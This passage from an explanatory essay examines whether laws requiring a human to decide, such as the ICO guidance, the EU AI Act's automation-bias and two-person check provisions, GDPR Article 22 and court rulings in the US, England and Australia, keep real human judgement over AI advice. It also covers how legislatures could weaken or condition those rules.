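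A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues shows how jurors might respond. More than 1,300 American adults judged a radiologist who had missed a disease. When the disease was a brain bleed, 50% sided with the patient if the AI had missed it too, compared with about 73% if the AI had spotted it. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so disagreeing with the AI made the mistake look worse.

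This pressure falls mainly on doctors, firms and local engineers. The United States lets people sue the federal government for negligence, but not over policy choices that the law leaves to officials' discretion. English judges are also reluctant to find policy decisions negligent. In reported cases, no court appears to have struck down a government decision or awarded damages because a minister refused an AI's advice.

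### What a signature preserves

A law that requires a human decision works only if somebody can tell whether a human made it. Stevens & Bolton, a law firm, explains that under the ICO's draft guidance the person must have real authority, understand the basis of the machine's output and be able to override it. Approving every recommendation does not count as deciding.

Organisations often fall short of this. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the regulator talked to more than 30 employers and found they often relied solely on recruitment software without effective oversight. ICO (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance, mentions evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

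Courts rarely examine an official's private reasoning. In a dispute over the fees that livestock agents could charge in Kansas City, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1936 that the official who decides must consider the evidence. But when the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said nobody should have questioned the agriculture secretary about how he had studied the record. So an official must consider the evidence, but a court will usually accept a signed document as proof that she did, unless there are strong signs of bad faith.

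Australian judges took the requirement more literally in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A man received a computer-generated letter from the tax office that appeared to reduce what he owed. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The rule that a person must decide therefore hurt the man, who had trusted the letter.

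The AI Act tries to improve human overseers' judgement by requiring that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce, and that placing it on suppliers neglects causes of the bias in a system's design and the setting where people use it. For example, an on-screen warning will not do much to help an official who must approve 400 files by evening.

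For systems that identify people by face or other physical features, the act also requires two people to confirm a match, though governments can exempt the police and border authorities. If each person independently catches 20% of errors, together they catch 36%. But if both trust the system for the same reason, they may miss the same errors, and the second check would then add almost nothing.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, favours a proposal by the researcher Ben Green. Under it, an institution would have to justify using an AI system, evaluate it, and submit to democratic review and approval, instead of relying on an official to catch mistakes later. This would suit a finance ministry well, because a legislature could examine the system's record before ministers came to depend on it.

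Requiring a person's signature preserves human judgement only if the signer has the time and knowledge to check the advice and can bear the consequences of refusing it. Otherwise her control is nominal. The requirement still has some value, because she keeps the legal power to refuse if the system begins to fail, and a court knows whom to hold responsible.

### What a legislature could repeal

Governments have already started to weaken some of these protections. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, including the delay to the AI Act. The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and that complying had become a heavier burden than expected. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* links the package to the Commission's plan for making Europe more competitive.

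The Commission also proposed a change to Article 22 that, according to the digital-rights group EDRi (2026), would have moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states resisted, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. The governments still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had yet to adopt a position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

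These changes show that economic competition can weaken rules on human decisions. But the competition was over the cost of doing business, and nobody claimed that Europe was falling behind because its ministers overrode good advice. The resistance to changing Article 22 also shows that governments do not give up every protection at once.

Some protections are much easier to remove than others. A president can replace a White House memo without asking Congress, as Trump's administration did with its predecessor's guidance on AI within three months of taking office. The right to due process in the US Constitution, which Loomis relied on, is very hard to change. In England a clear statute can override the judges' rules on delegation. In 1998, long before fears of losing an AI race, Parliament passed one that lets a computer make decisions on social security benefits.

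A legislature could also leave the minister's power intact but make it harder to use, as Canada's has done with the power to overrule the central bank. The EU similarly requires governments to follow some assessments by national fiscal councils or explain publicly why they will not. The finance minister could still keep the reduced tax rate on food and heating if her parliament extended that rule to AI advice, but she would have to publish her reasons.
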